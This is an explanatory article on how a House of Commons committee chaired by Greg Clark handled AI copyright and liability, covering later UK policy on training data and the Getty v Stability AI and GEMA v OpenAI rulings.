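# Copyright and liability in the Commons committee reports on AI governance chaired by Greg Clark

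## What the committee said about copyright and liability

Between October 2022 and May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Greg Clark, examined how the United Kingdom should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), published in August 2023, named twelve challenges for policymakers. Its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published in May 2024, proposed an answer to each.

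The eighth challenge was intellectual property and copyright. Developers, the companies that build AI models, train them on huge amounts of writing, music and pictures. Much of that material belongs to other people, many of whom complain that nobody asked their permission. The ninth challenge was liability, meaning who should be held responsible when AI harms someone. The committee covered these two subjects in sixteen numbered paragraphs across both reports, so this section can set out its views almost in full.

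### The committee and its inquiry

The House of Commons appoints select committees to scrutinise government departments. This one examined the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A select committee can call for written submissions, question ministers and other witnesses in public, and publish recommendations. The government replies to these in writing, but the committee cannot make law or oblige ministers to do what it recommends.

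The committee ran into that limit during this inquiry. In its interim report, it asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the annual statement of the laws a government means to pass, but the speech in November 2023 did not include one. On 13 December 2023, Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, gave evidence, which the committee published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clark began by asking whether to expect a bill in that session of Parliament, and Donelan said no.

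Clark was the Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells. Five other Conservatives, four Labour members and one member of the Scottish National Party sat on the committee with him. As chair he opened the questioning and spoke to the press, but the whole committee agreed the text of the reports, so they don't necessarily reflect his personal opinions.

The committee opened the inquiry on 20 October 2022 and set 25 November as the deadline for written submissions, according to its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* inquiry page. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so the call for evidence went out before most people had used a chatbot of this kind. The committee received more than 100 submissions and had heard 24 witnesses by the interim report and 33 by the end. Its members travelled to Boston, Washington and Brussels. With a general election coming, they agreed the final report on 23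 May 2024 and published it on 28 May. They addressed it to the next government, and the committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, noted that it was the last report of that Parliament.

### Two areas of law

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy a work and issue copies to the public. In the UK it arises automatically when somebody writes, composes, draws or records something original. The owner, or rights holder, can refuse to let other people use the work or can grant them permission, called a licence, usually for payment. Anyone who copies a substantial part of the work without a licence infringes the copyright unless a copyright exception in law allows that particular use. The relevant exception here covers text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can analyse them. UK policy papers take this to include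 training AI models. Since 2014 UK law has allowed text and data mining for non-commercial research, which excludes a company training a model to sell. *UK AI Copyright Explainer* (2025), published by the technology trade body CCIA, contrasts this with the European Union, where an exception also covers commercial mining, and with the United States, where AI firms rely on the broader doctrine of fair use.

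Civil liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. If the injured person has a contract with whoever caused the loss, the contract may settle who pays. Without one, the injured person normally has to prove negligence, which means showing that the other side owed a duty to take care, failed to do so, and caused the damage as a result. If nobody was negligent and nobody promised a result, losses "usually lie where they fall", meaning the victim bears them, according to *UKJT consultation*, the law firm CMS's summary of a legal taskforce's draft statement on AI harms. Product liability is the main exception. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, claimants can recover for death, injury and some property damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. That covers AI built into a physical product such as a car. The law firm Pinsent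 Masons says it is unclear how far the Act applies to IT systems more generally.

### Copyright: a principle, then a bargain

The committee's interim report said that some AI models and tools use other people's content, and that policy must establish the rights of the originators, which "must be enforced". Music industry witnesses had objected to unlicensed copying, while librarians regretted that ministers had dropped a plan for a wider copyright exception. The committee recorded the creative industries' hope for a licensing framework and said that pending court cases would probably set precedents. It also described a voluntary code of practice that the Intellectual Property Office, a government agency, was trying to agree with the technology, creative and research sectors, but it did not choose a mechanism itself.

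The Intellectual Property Office wanted the code to help AI firms get access to copyrighted works for training and, in return, to give rights holders protections such as labels on AI-generated output. The government had said that it might legislate if the parties could not agree or if firms did not adopt the code. It expected a draft by the end of July 2023. The committee signed off the interim report on 19 July but published it on 31 August, after that date had passed.

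In January 2024, ministers were still promising a code for early that year and confirmed that they would not go ahead with a broad exception for text and data mining, according to the summary of their reply to the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee in the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government response to CMS AI and creative technology report published* (2024). A month later, the government conceded that the working group had been unable to agree and said that ministers from two departments would bring forward their own proposals. Meanwhile, litigation was growing, and Clark's committee named the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, as among the most prominent.

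By May 2024 a code was no longer on its way, and the committee wrote its final report with some impatience. It said the status quo lets developers potentially enjoy "unlimited, free use of copyrighted material" while negotiations are stalled. This concerns bargaining power as much as law, because a developer that can keep training during the talks has little reason to finish them, while the rights holder loses by waiting.

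The recommendation has several parts, and the committee did not put them all with equal force. It told the government, or its successor, to make sure that the discussions ended in an approach that could be put into practice. It then described what such an approach would probably contain. It thought that three things seemed inevitable or very likely:

- a financial settlement for past infringements by AI developers;
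- a negotiated licensing framework for future uses;
- a new authority to run the arrangement.

The committee's firm demands were that there be a deal and that the government, together with international partners, enforce one if voluntary talks failed. The settlement and the authority are strictly forecasts of what that deal would look like.

A settlement for "past infringements" assumes that developers had infringed copyright, which the courts were then being asked to decide. The committee cited no judgment against any developer, and its previous paragraph referred to the "alleged" use of protected works. The committee may have meant only that developers would pay to settle old claims, as parties to lawsuits often do without admitting liability, but the text doesn't make this clear.

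The final report is firmer than the interim report about means but softer about principle. In 2023 the committee wanted rights established and enforced, whereas in 2024 it wanted ministers to "broker a fair, sustainable solution" and accepted that there would be "inevitable trade-offs". The difference could be large for a novelist or a composer, who could refuse the use of their work if they had an enforceable right. Under a brokered framework they might get payment without a veto, or might have both, and the committee did not say which it had in mind. Nor did it discuss price, how to divide the settlement among millions of works, or what powers the new authority should have. Its recommendation did widen the subject by covering works used to "train and run" AI models, although its heading refers only to training.

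In the same report, under the heading of access to data, the committee also proposed that government help AI start-ups by opening anonymised public data, from sources such as the National Health Service and the BBC, through a National Data Bank. It did not connect this with copyright, but a data bank would give smaller developers a lawful supply of training material. That supply would be more useful if only rich companies could afford a licensing scheme.

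### Liability: a question, then a procedure

In its interim report, the committee framed the liability challenge as whether the developers or providers of AI models and tools "bear any liability" if third parties use them to do harm. It attributed the difficulty to the supply chain, meaning all the parties between the making of a model and its use. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, researchers at Cambridge, had described chains that ran through cloud services, data centres and outside data suppliers, often across borders. The committee also quoted a research institute and a leading developer, both in favour of spreading responsibility along the chain, but reached no conclusion of its own.

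In February 2024, replying to a consultation on their AI white paper, ministers listed the allocation of liability across the supply chain as a key policy question but did not answer it. They acknowledged that many respondents wanted the government to step in, and said they would ask experts whether civil or criminal law needed updating. Around the same time, a House of Lords committee recommended a Law Commission review of liability for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. According to Pinsent Masons, the government replied later in 2024 that it had engaged legal experts to look at liability for harms from highly capable general-purpose models.

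In its final report, the committee said that nobody who uses AI to inflict harm should escape the consequences, "whether they are a developer, deployer, or intermediary". (A deployer is whoever puts an AI model or tool to use in a product or organisation.) It asked the next government and the sectoral regulators to work together across departments to publish guidance on where liability for harmful uses falls under existing law. It said regulators should give developers and deployers further guidance when needed. It also recommended that future governments and regulators, where appropriate, establish liability by statute rather than simply leave it to case law.

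This is a procedure for finding an answer, and it leaves the committee's original question open. Saying that a developer who inflicts harm must face the consequences does not settle what happens when a developer sells a sound tool and a stranger misuses it. The wording also fits deliberate harm much better than accidents. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour, even though the hospital, the vendor and the developer all behaved reasonably. None of them used AI to inflict harm, but the patient is still worse off.

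Guidance would help most where the law is clear but businesses do not know it. It would help much less where the law is unsettled, as with product liability for software, because a regulator could then only report that the point is open. The committee seems to have recognised this, since it added the sentence about statute, but it gave no example of when statute would be appropriate. It had at least said that the government should step in on copyright if voluntary talks failed, but it named no such trigger for liability.

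The committee was more direct about fake videos and recordings in election campaigns. It said that regulators should act against online platforms that were slow to remove them or had helped to spread them, including by holding senior leaders personally liable. Under the liability heading, it never set out who should be penalised, for what, and how. It also warned that its answers to all twelve challenges were "provisional illustrations" of what policy might be.

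### Clark's own remarks

Clark's public comments on the two reports did not directly address copyright or liability. In the committee's press notice of August 2023, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, he spoke of risks to "long-established and cherished rights", but his examples were personal privacy and national security. In May 2024 he focused on testing the outputs of AI models, on regulators short of money, and on the need for the next government to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack powers. He came closest to either subject in February 2024, when he said in *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance* that an effective framework offering "certainty and security" to individuals, consumers and industry should address all twelve challenges.

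Ministers wrote in their white paper that they expected to place a duty on regulators to have regard to the government's principles for AI. At the hearing with Donelan in December 2023, Clark asked how a one-clause bill creating that duty could possibly stifle innovation. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect alone, and that rushing would help nobody. Clark also asked whether the government should formally analyse gaps in regulators' powers, but Donelan did not commit to doing so. By February 2024 the government had agreed to an analysis, and Clark welcomed it.

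At the same session he was sceptical of large AI companies that profess enthusiasm for public policy and voluntary commitments, saying "they would say that, wouldn't they?" He worried that established firms might use regulation to block their competitors. These remarks don't establish his view of the copyright talks, although those were voluntary too. No member of the committee raised copyright or liability with the Secretary of State in that morning's 67 questions on AI.

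### How ministers replied

The government's reply to the interim report appeared on 16 November 2023 as House of Commons paper HC 248, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Ministers said that they agreed with the twelve challenges. According to *Governance of AI Report*, by the law firm Wiggin, they treated copyright, liability and bias as risks created or worsened by foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They listed what they had done so far, including the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a taskforce on the most advanced models and the new AI Safety Institute. These measures were mostly meant to find out whether powerful models are dangerous. They offered little to a photographer who wanted payment for training data or a business that wanted to know whether it could be sued. Ministers said that they did not want to rush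 to legislate.

The government's reply to the final report came more than seven months later, when Labour was in office. It was published on 10 January 2025 as paper HC 591, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon, which had given evidence to the inquiry, counted a response to each of 62 recommendations. In *Governance of AI* he lists copyright and liability among a dozen or so challenges, and summarises the government's answer to the whole group as an account of work under way across departments, regulators and other bodies. His examples are a public register of algorithms used in the public sector, a consultation on management standards for AI, and a central team that monitors AI risk, none of which would settle a copyright claim or determine who is liable.

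Ministers were more definite about legislation, agreeing that the UK needed a law specific to AI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But they had in mind "highly targeted" rules for the "handful of companies" (quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*) that develop the most powerful systems. The committee's liability recommendation was much broader, extending to every deployer and intermediary in the supply chain.

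The government launched a consultation on copyright and AI on 17 December 2024, less than four weeks before it replied to the committee, and kept it open until 25 February 2025, according to a ministerial answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2025). The committee had asked ministers to end the discussions, but the consultation started a new round. CCIA noted that one of the consultation's main questions was whether to extend the UK's copyright exception to commercial uses, which would let developers train on many works without the licences the committee had wanted them to negotiate.

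## Should AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work?

To train a generative model, a developer copies billions of pieces of text, images or sound, often using crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The developer cleans these copies and runs them through the model, which picks up statistical patterns from them. The finished model may not contain any of the works, although it sometimes memorises passages that appear repeatedly in the training data. The dispute is mainly about whether developers currently need a licence for the copies they make during this process, and whether they should.

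### What each side wants

UK Music, which represents the British music industry, and Hayleigh Bosher, a specialist in copyright law, both told Clark's committee that AI developers should need permission to train on copyrighted work and should pay for it. UK Music repeated this in the 2024–25 consultation, saying that consent "must be obtained, never assumed", according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bosher later told a House of Lords inquiry that using a protected work without permission is enough to infringe, and that how a developer makes the copy hardly matters. People who hold this view generally think the law is already clear but rights holders can't enforce it.

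The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) sided firmly with copyright holders. It recommended a "licensing-first" approach, with a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data. It also argued that AI firms would not be lobbying for a new exception if they thought the existing ones clearly covered them. That is a fair point, although a firm that expected to win in court might still want to avoid a lawsuit.

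Many AI firms instead want an exception that allows text and data mining for any purpose. OpenAI told the government that American exceptions, including fair use, had given it the confidence to invest in the United States. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said that anything narrower would entrench the tech giants' advantage. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance told Clark's committee that it regretted ministers' decision to drop such an exception. By the later consultation, it was asking for a narrower exception for research, open to everyone and covering partnerships with companies.

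Some technology witnesses told the Lords that a model learns from works much as a person does, and that nobody infringes copyright by reading a novel and being influenced by it. The US Copyright Office has rejected the comparison, saying that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and can produce competing works at enormous speed. Google and the trade body CCIA also argued that no single work matters to a model, and CCIA's witness put the contribution of any one item at "in effect, zero". But Google itself says the collection as a whole is indispensable. The small contribution of each work would make separate pricing awkward, but it does not mean the whole collection should be free.

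The third position is an exception with an opt-out, which the Labour government preferred in December 2024. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, such as an open web page, unless the rights holder had opted out in a machine-readable form. They would also have to be more open about what they had used. The European Union has a similar exception. RELX, a publisher of academic journals, thought this approach could "bridge the gap" between the two camps with the right safeguards, and Google supported a modified version.

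### How policy changed between 2014 and 2026

The 2014 exception covers works the user can lawfully access, but only for non-commercial research. Google and Microsoft told the Lords that commercial and non-commercial research are now hard to separate, since universities and companies develop AI together, often with a product in mind. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, replied that the restriction was "a feature, not a bug", because it stops research collections from being used for commercial training.

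In June 2022 the Conservative government proposed to extend the exception to any purpose, with no opt-out. It withdrew the plan in February 2023 after protests from the creative industries and turned to the voluntary code, which had failed by February 2024. Labour came to power that July and opened its own consultation in December. It received 11,520 responses to four options:

| Option | What it would do | Share of respondents in favour |
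|---|---|---|
| No change | Keep copyright law as it is | 10% |
| Stronger copyright | Require licences in all cases, with transparency duties | 81% |
| Broad exception | Allow training on any lawfully accessed work, with no opt-out | "Very low", the least of the four |
| Exception with opt-out | Allow training unless the rights holder objects, with transparency duties | 3% |

These shares are a poor guide to public opinion because most responses came from the creative side and many people sent template letters. But the opt-out was unpopular with AI firms too. Several developers of large models said that so many rights holders would opt out that the exception would be of little use.

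While the consultation was open, the House of Lords was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and Baroness Kidron proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries signed a letter in support, while a group of AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments a serious threat to Britain's prospects in AI. The Act that Parliament passed instead required ministers to publish a report on the subject. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the deadline as nine months from 19 June 2025. Ministers published their report on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

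In that report the government said an exception with an opt-out was "no longer" its preferred way forward. It also declined, for now, to pursue a broad exception, change the law on models trained abroad, or intervene in the licensing market, so the 2014 law stays in place. It promised to gather more evidence, work with industry on good practice in transparency, and consider a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research or for public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online.

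Ministers have now backed away from a copyright exception twice. The Conservatives said outright that they would not proceed with their 2022 plan, which would have taken away rights holders' power to refuse. Labour has only said that it no longer prefers its 2024 plan, which would have kept that power for rights holders who managed to use it. Twelve days before the government reported, the Lords committee asked it to rule out any exception with an opt-out, but it did not.

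The Lords also wanted a final decision within a year. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights* (2026), called for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response. In its August 2026 reply, the government said it was still considering such a duty as part of a review of how creators can control their work online. It repeated that it would not change copyright law until it was confident the changes would work for both industries.

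### Would an exception bring investment to the UK?

CCIA and the consultancy Europe Economics estimated that the UK would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial exception, and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. In their survey of people in the British AI sector, 66% said they would take projects abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and the UK didn't. This evidence is flawed because it relies partly on what interested parties say they would do and leaves out any loss to the creative industries.

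The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out alongside the March report and is much more cautious. Officials did not put a money value on the costs and benefits of any option, and did not recommend one. They did give some large figures for the economy, which are easy to misread:

- Use of AI across the whole economy could add £55–140 billion to annual output in 2030, based on an estimate by the OECD.
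- The British AI sector produced about £12 billion in 2024 and could produce £20–90 billion in 2030.
- The creative industries produced £146 billion in 2024, but £62 billion of this came from software and computer services, a category that includes many AI firms.

None of these is an estimate of what an exception would add. The first depends on businesses using AI, and British businesses can already use models trained in America. Developing the most advanced models, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about attracting training, contributed about £2 billion in 2024.

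Some evidence suggests that copyright holds back AI development in the UK. Officials knew of no frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) being trained in British data centres, and thought current law effectively prevents it. UK companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, around 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. But the UK government also blamed energy costs and a shortage of computing power. The British AI sector more than doubled its output between 2023 and 2024 without any change in copyright law, and only about 1% of businesses said that legal risks from copyright were stopping or delaying their use of AI.

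Witnesses to the Lords disagreed about how much weight to give copyright. The technology trade body techUK ranked it roughly equal to energy prices and access to capital, while the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, found little evidence that it was the main reason AI companies put their operations elsewhere. The available figures seem to support the Centre's view better.

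Small firms that adapt existing models to specialist tasks would probably benefit most from an exception, because they often need to copy material in the UK and can't easily move the work abroad. It would matter much less to large American developers, at least while American law lets them train at home. If American courts ruled against developers, a British exception would become far more attractive to them, and rights holders would lose more from it because they could otherwise sell those developers licences.

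The large figure for AI use is relevant to the toughest version of the permission policy, the stronger copyright option. Under this option, developers could offer a model in Britain only if they had followed UK copyright law when training it, even if they trained it abroad. That might produce more licences, or some developers might delay their models or keep them out of the country. Meta held back a Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. However, officials noted that leading firms had not withdrawn their models in response to the EU's transparency requirements.

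### Do opt-outs work in practice?

The most common opt-out tool is robots.txt, a small file on a website that lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. It suits a newspaper that controls its own site, and by one estimate 79% of leading news sites use some form of protection against AI crawlers. It is much less useful to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. She can put a "do not train" tag in the image file, but social media platforms often remove such tags when someone uploads the picture. A central register of reserved works, which the European Commission is studying, would avoid that problem, but someone would have to build it and developers would have to check it.

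Crawlers can also ignore the signal. The News Media Association accused some AI developers of disguising their crawlers as human readers. Even if a crawler complies, a publisher that blocks it to avoid AI training may also disappear from search results if the same crawler is used for both.

Many rights holders want an opt-out to cover every copy of a work, wherever it is and whenever they opt out, but developers object. OpenAI said that it would then have to recheck its data before each training run, remove newly opted-out works and retrain. Developers would prefer to honour only opt-outs that are in place when they collect a work, which would not protect works they have already collected.

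If opting out of the exception is easy, rights holders will withdraw most valuable works and developers will gain little. If it is hard, the exception will work much like the broad one that rights holders oppose, and individual artists will be hurt most because they have the least time to opt out. The government said it could not predict which would happen. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that there was no "workable opt-out proposal on the table".

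Experience in the EU supports this. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences for publishers and authors, complained that there was no standard way to opt out and little means of knowing whether developers complied. OpenAI, which wants an exception, said that rights holders there express reservations in so many ways that developers struggle to identify them. The present tools are probably inadequate, since opponents in the debate both find fault with them. Better ones may come, as researchers are combining tags with invisible watermarks and digital fingerprints so that a work remains identifiable after someone removes the tag. But plain text is difficult to mark this way, and a British opt-out would not legally bind a developer that trains in the United States.

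### Can licensing reach small creators?

AI developers buy licences for some copyrighted work. Researchers at the University of Glasgow counted 14 deals in 2024 with content providers whose parent company was British, all of them in news or academic publishing. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the American media group, is worth an estimated £40 million a year, and smaller news deals reportedly bring in about £4 million. The buyers mostly want large catalogues or specialist material that they can't find elsewhere, which an illustrator with a few hundred drawings doesn't have.

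Some of the licensing money reaches individual creators. The publisher HarperCollins reportedly asked its authors to agree to AI training for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Other creators may have signed their rights away years ago, and the company that now owns those rights can sell a licence without asking them. The Council of Music Makers, which represents musicians and songwriters, wants developers to obtain specific consent from the creator instead of relying on "generic terms in old agreements".

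Collective licensing is the obvious remedy. A society negotiates for thousands of members, grants a single licence and shares out the fees. British societies represent more than 600,000 rights holders and distributed over £2.5 billion to them in 2024–25. The Copyright Licensing Agency is developing a licence for training generative AI with bodies that represent authors and publishers. British law allows an approved society to license works by people who have not joined it, unless they opt out, but no such scheme is running.

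Willing parties to collective licensing are hard to find. DACS, which collects royalties for visual artists, said that AI developers had been unwilling to negotiate, and OpenAI told the government that collective licensing should not be encouraged. Small creators need collective licensing most, but the biggest rights holders have good reason to stay out of it. The record industry body BPI prefers direct deals because they pay more.

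Developers also say that each work would earn very little. That may be true of most web pages, but the UK government estimates that the worldwide market in training data was only about 1% of global AI investment in 2024, so the industry could evidently afford to spend more. The figure is low partly because developers have taken so much material without paying, which makes it a poor guide to what licences for everything would cost.

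### Testing the committee's settlement

Clark's committee expected a payment for past infringements, a licensing framework and a new authority. Developers still dispute that they infringed. In the United States, however, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which the legal press reported in September 2025.

Anthropic had taken unauthorised copies of books from "shadow libraries", pirate collections on the internet, to build a central library. According to the Lords committee, a US court would not accept this as fair use because the source was illegal. Anthropic faced heavy damages and settled with the books' authors.

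This shows that a developer can afford to pay many creators at once, but it's a weak precedent for what Clark's committee had in mind. The case depended on the books having come from a pirate library, and a photographer whose pictures were copied from openly available web pages couldn't make that argument. The authors were also already suing in the country where the developer could be liable for damages. British rights holders have struggled to get that far, because the large developers mostly train their models abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the UK.

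AI developers and rights holders are agreeing licences for future use, but through private deals rather than the negotiated framework the committee thought likely. The committee wanted the government to step in if talks failed, but both industries have since told ministers to stay out of licensing. UK Music called voluntary, market-driven licensing "a proven model", and techUK also wanted industry to lead. Creative groups would rather the government forced developers to disclose their training data, which they believe would lead to licences.

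India has considered a more complete scheme. Under a proposal from late 2025, developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and would pay royalties once they began to sell the resulting system. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. This would spare small creators from negotiating, but they could not refuse to let developers use their work. The UK government doubts that the two sides would ever agree on a fair price.

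The UK may still need a new authority for a different job, checking that developers disclose the works they train on. In a survey by one artists' society, only 22% of respondents could say that a developer had used their work for training, while 63% were unsure. Creators who don't know whether their work was used can't claim compensation or ask for a licence fee. The UK government has acknowledged that enforcing a duty of disclosure, if ministers impose one, might take a new regulator, but it has not worked out how to fund it.

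## What the courts have decided about AI training and outputs

Clark's committee said in its interim report that pending cases would probably set precedents on copyright and AI. UK courts have set few so far. The leading case, Getty Images v Stability AI, went to trial in June 2025 and ended without a ruling on whether a developer needs a licence to train on copyrighted work. The High Court decided a narrower point about models trained abroad, and Getty has appealed. A German court has gone further on whether a model can contain copies of the works used to train it.

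### Why Getty's training claim fell away

Getty Images licenses photographs, video and illustrations to customers such as newspapers and advertisers. The pictures on its websites carry a watermark, which customers can remove only by paying for a licence. Stability AI, an English company, develops Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. In January 2023 Getty complained that someone had scraped 12 million links to its content to train the models Stability was offering. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some of Getty's copyrighted pictures.

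UK copyright covers only copying in the UK. Stability had stored its training images on cloud computers rented from Amazon. Getty had no evidence that any training took place in the UK, so it dropped its training claim shortly before closing submissions. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the claim failed because of where the computers were, even though Stability was a UK-registered company with developers in the country.

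Getty dropped two other claims at the same time. One alleged that some of Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed Getty's copyright, but Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. The other alleged that Stability had infringed Getty's database rights, and it depended on the other two dropped claims. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later had the court's order record that Getty had pursued these claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on them.

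A British photographer whose pictures were copied abroad may have to sue in the country where the copying happened, rather than in the UK. Getty is now suing in California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, after withdrawing an earlier case in Delaware.

### Is an imported model an "infringing copy"?

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which is importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else may have made. The usual defendant is an importer of pirated goods. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a claimant must show that the defendant imported, sold or distributed an "article" that it knew, or had reason to believe, was an infringing copy.

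Section 27(3) treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because training the model required copying Getty's pictures, which would have been an infringement if done in the UK. On this view, it didn't matter whether the finished model contained any of the pictures.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, which the High Court decided on 4 November 2025, Stability argued that an "article" had to be a physical object and that an infringing copy had to be a copy. The judge rejected the first argument and accepted the second.

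On the first point, she noted that the Act defines copying to include storing a work electronically "in any medium". Cloud storage did not exist in 1988, but courts generally interpret statutes in light of later technology. If the Act covered only physical articles, authors would have no protection against people dealing in electronic copies. This part of her reasoning also helps rights holders in cases that don't involve AI.

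On the second, both sides relied on Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge ruled that the chip was an infringing copy for as long as it contained the data. Getty took this to mean that an article need not keep a copy to be an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Smith agreed, but said it must have contained one at some point. Training on pictures changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's works, so the model was not an infringing copy and the claim failed.

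Getty's reading fits the wording of section 27(3), which concerns how an article was made. It would also stop companies from copying works abroad and bringing the benefits back to Britain. The judge said Parliament could not have meant to catch a model that was not an infringing copy, but this assumes the meaning that the parties were disputing. Her reading does have a practical advantage. Under Getty's interpretation, which Stability called "exorbitant", an unlicensed copy made during production would be enough, so a textbook printed overseas might be an infringing copy because its author had photocopied somebody else's chapter while writing it.

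### What Getty could have won

The judge also made findings of fact in case a higher court disagreed with her about the law. People in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. She held that these downloads counted as imports. She also found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, the facts that, on Getty's interpretation, would have made the model an infringing copy. In a staff chat in June 2022, participants expected people to complain that the model was "trained on our copyrighted data and we were not compensated".

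But Getty would have lost on DreamStudio, Stability's web-based service, under either interpretation. Users sent prompts to servers outside the UK and received pictures back, so nobody imported the model. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) saw this as a possible workaround for Stability even if Getty won its appeal. The result would be odd, because developers who let the public download their models could be liable, while those who kept their models on foreign servers, as many of the best-known AI services do, would not be.

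Getty also had trouble proving its rights in some of the works. It couldn't prove it owned two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane, because it couldn't show that the Getty company it named had employed the photographer when he took them. The judge held that only seven of 14 disputed sample licences were exclusive, the kind that normally allows a licensee to sue for infringement. If a large picture agency has this much difficulty documenting its rights, a claim covering millions of works by many different people would be very hard to run.

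### The trade mark finding

Getty won a small part of the case. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with distorted watermarks like those of Getty or its subsidiary iStock. The judge found that Stability infringed trade marks when version 1, used through Stability's own services, produced iStock watermarks, and when version 2 produced Getty watermarks.

The judge based these findings on three example images and said it was impossible to know how often similar watermarks had appeared in real life. There was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated such a watermark with the later versions. She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She did not give Stability permission to appeal against them, and the court ordered an inquiry into damages, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

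Trade mark law would rarely help a novelist or an illustrator whose work carries no registered mark. Even for Getty, it protected only the watermarks on the pictures.

### The appeal

In December 2025 Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. In her High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she said that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered in relation to an AI model.

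The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty asked the court to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK. The dispute is again over whether the model weights can be an infringing copy because of how Stability made them, even if they have never contained one. Taylor Wessing noted that the Court of Appeal might reach the same result as the High Court for different reasons. It could, for example, decide that an article must be physical after all.

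The record industry body BPI intervened in the appeal. Its members have an interest in the outcome because the same rule would apply to a music model trained abroad on their recordings. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* explains that even if Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", a court would still have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. This is a hypothetical version of the question Getty abandoned at trial, and the answer would matter to every developer thinking of training in Britain. If Getty loses, the question will probably have to wait for a case about training that took place in the UK.

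### Does a model contain copies of its training works?

Stable Diffusion is trained to remove noise from pictures. The developer's software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting what was added. It repeats this with an enormous number of captioned pictures. Each picture normally changes the weights only slightly, and the model improves fastest where many pictures share a pattern. Once trained, the model can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a new picture that fits the user's description.

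Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with the weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion, which took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The model therefore could not have stored all of its training pictures, though it could have stored a few.

Storing individual works in this way is called memorisation. The experts thought it happened mainly when the same picture appeared many times in the training data, or when the developer repeated the training too often. Unusual pictures that fit no wider pattern are especially likely to be memorised. A model can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise particular works. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion could produce images nearly identical to ones it had trained on.

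Getty, however, did not argue that the model contained copies of its pictures, and the judge had no evidence that it had memorised any. That concession limits how far her ruling applies to other cases. A claimant who could prove that a model had memorised a particular work would have a much better case under her test, at least if people in the UK could download the model.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. Unlike Getty, GEMA argued that the models themselves contained copies of the works. OpenAI said that its models did not store particular texts and only reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA,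 holding that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this amounted to copying them. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it allows copying for analysis and the models had kept the lyrics themselves.

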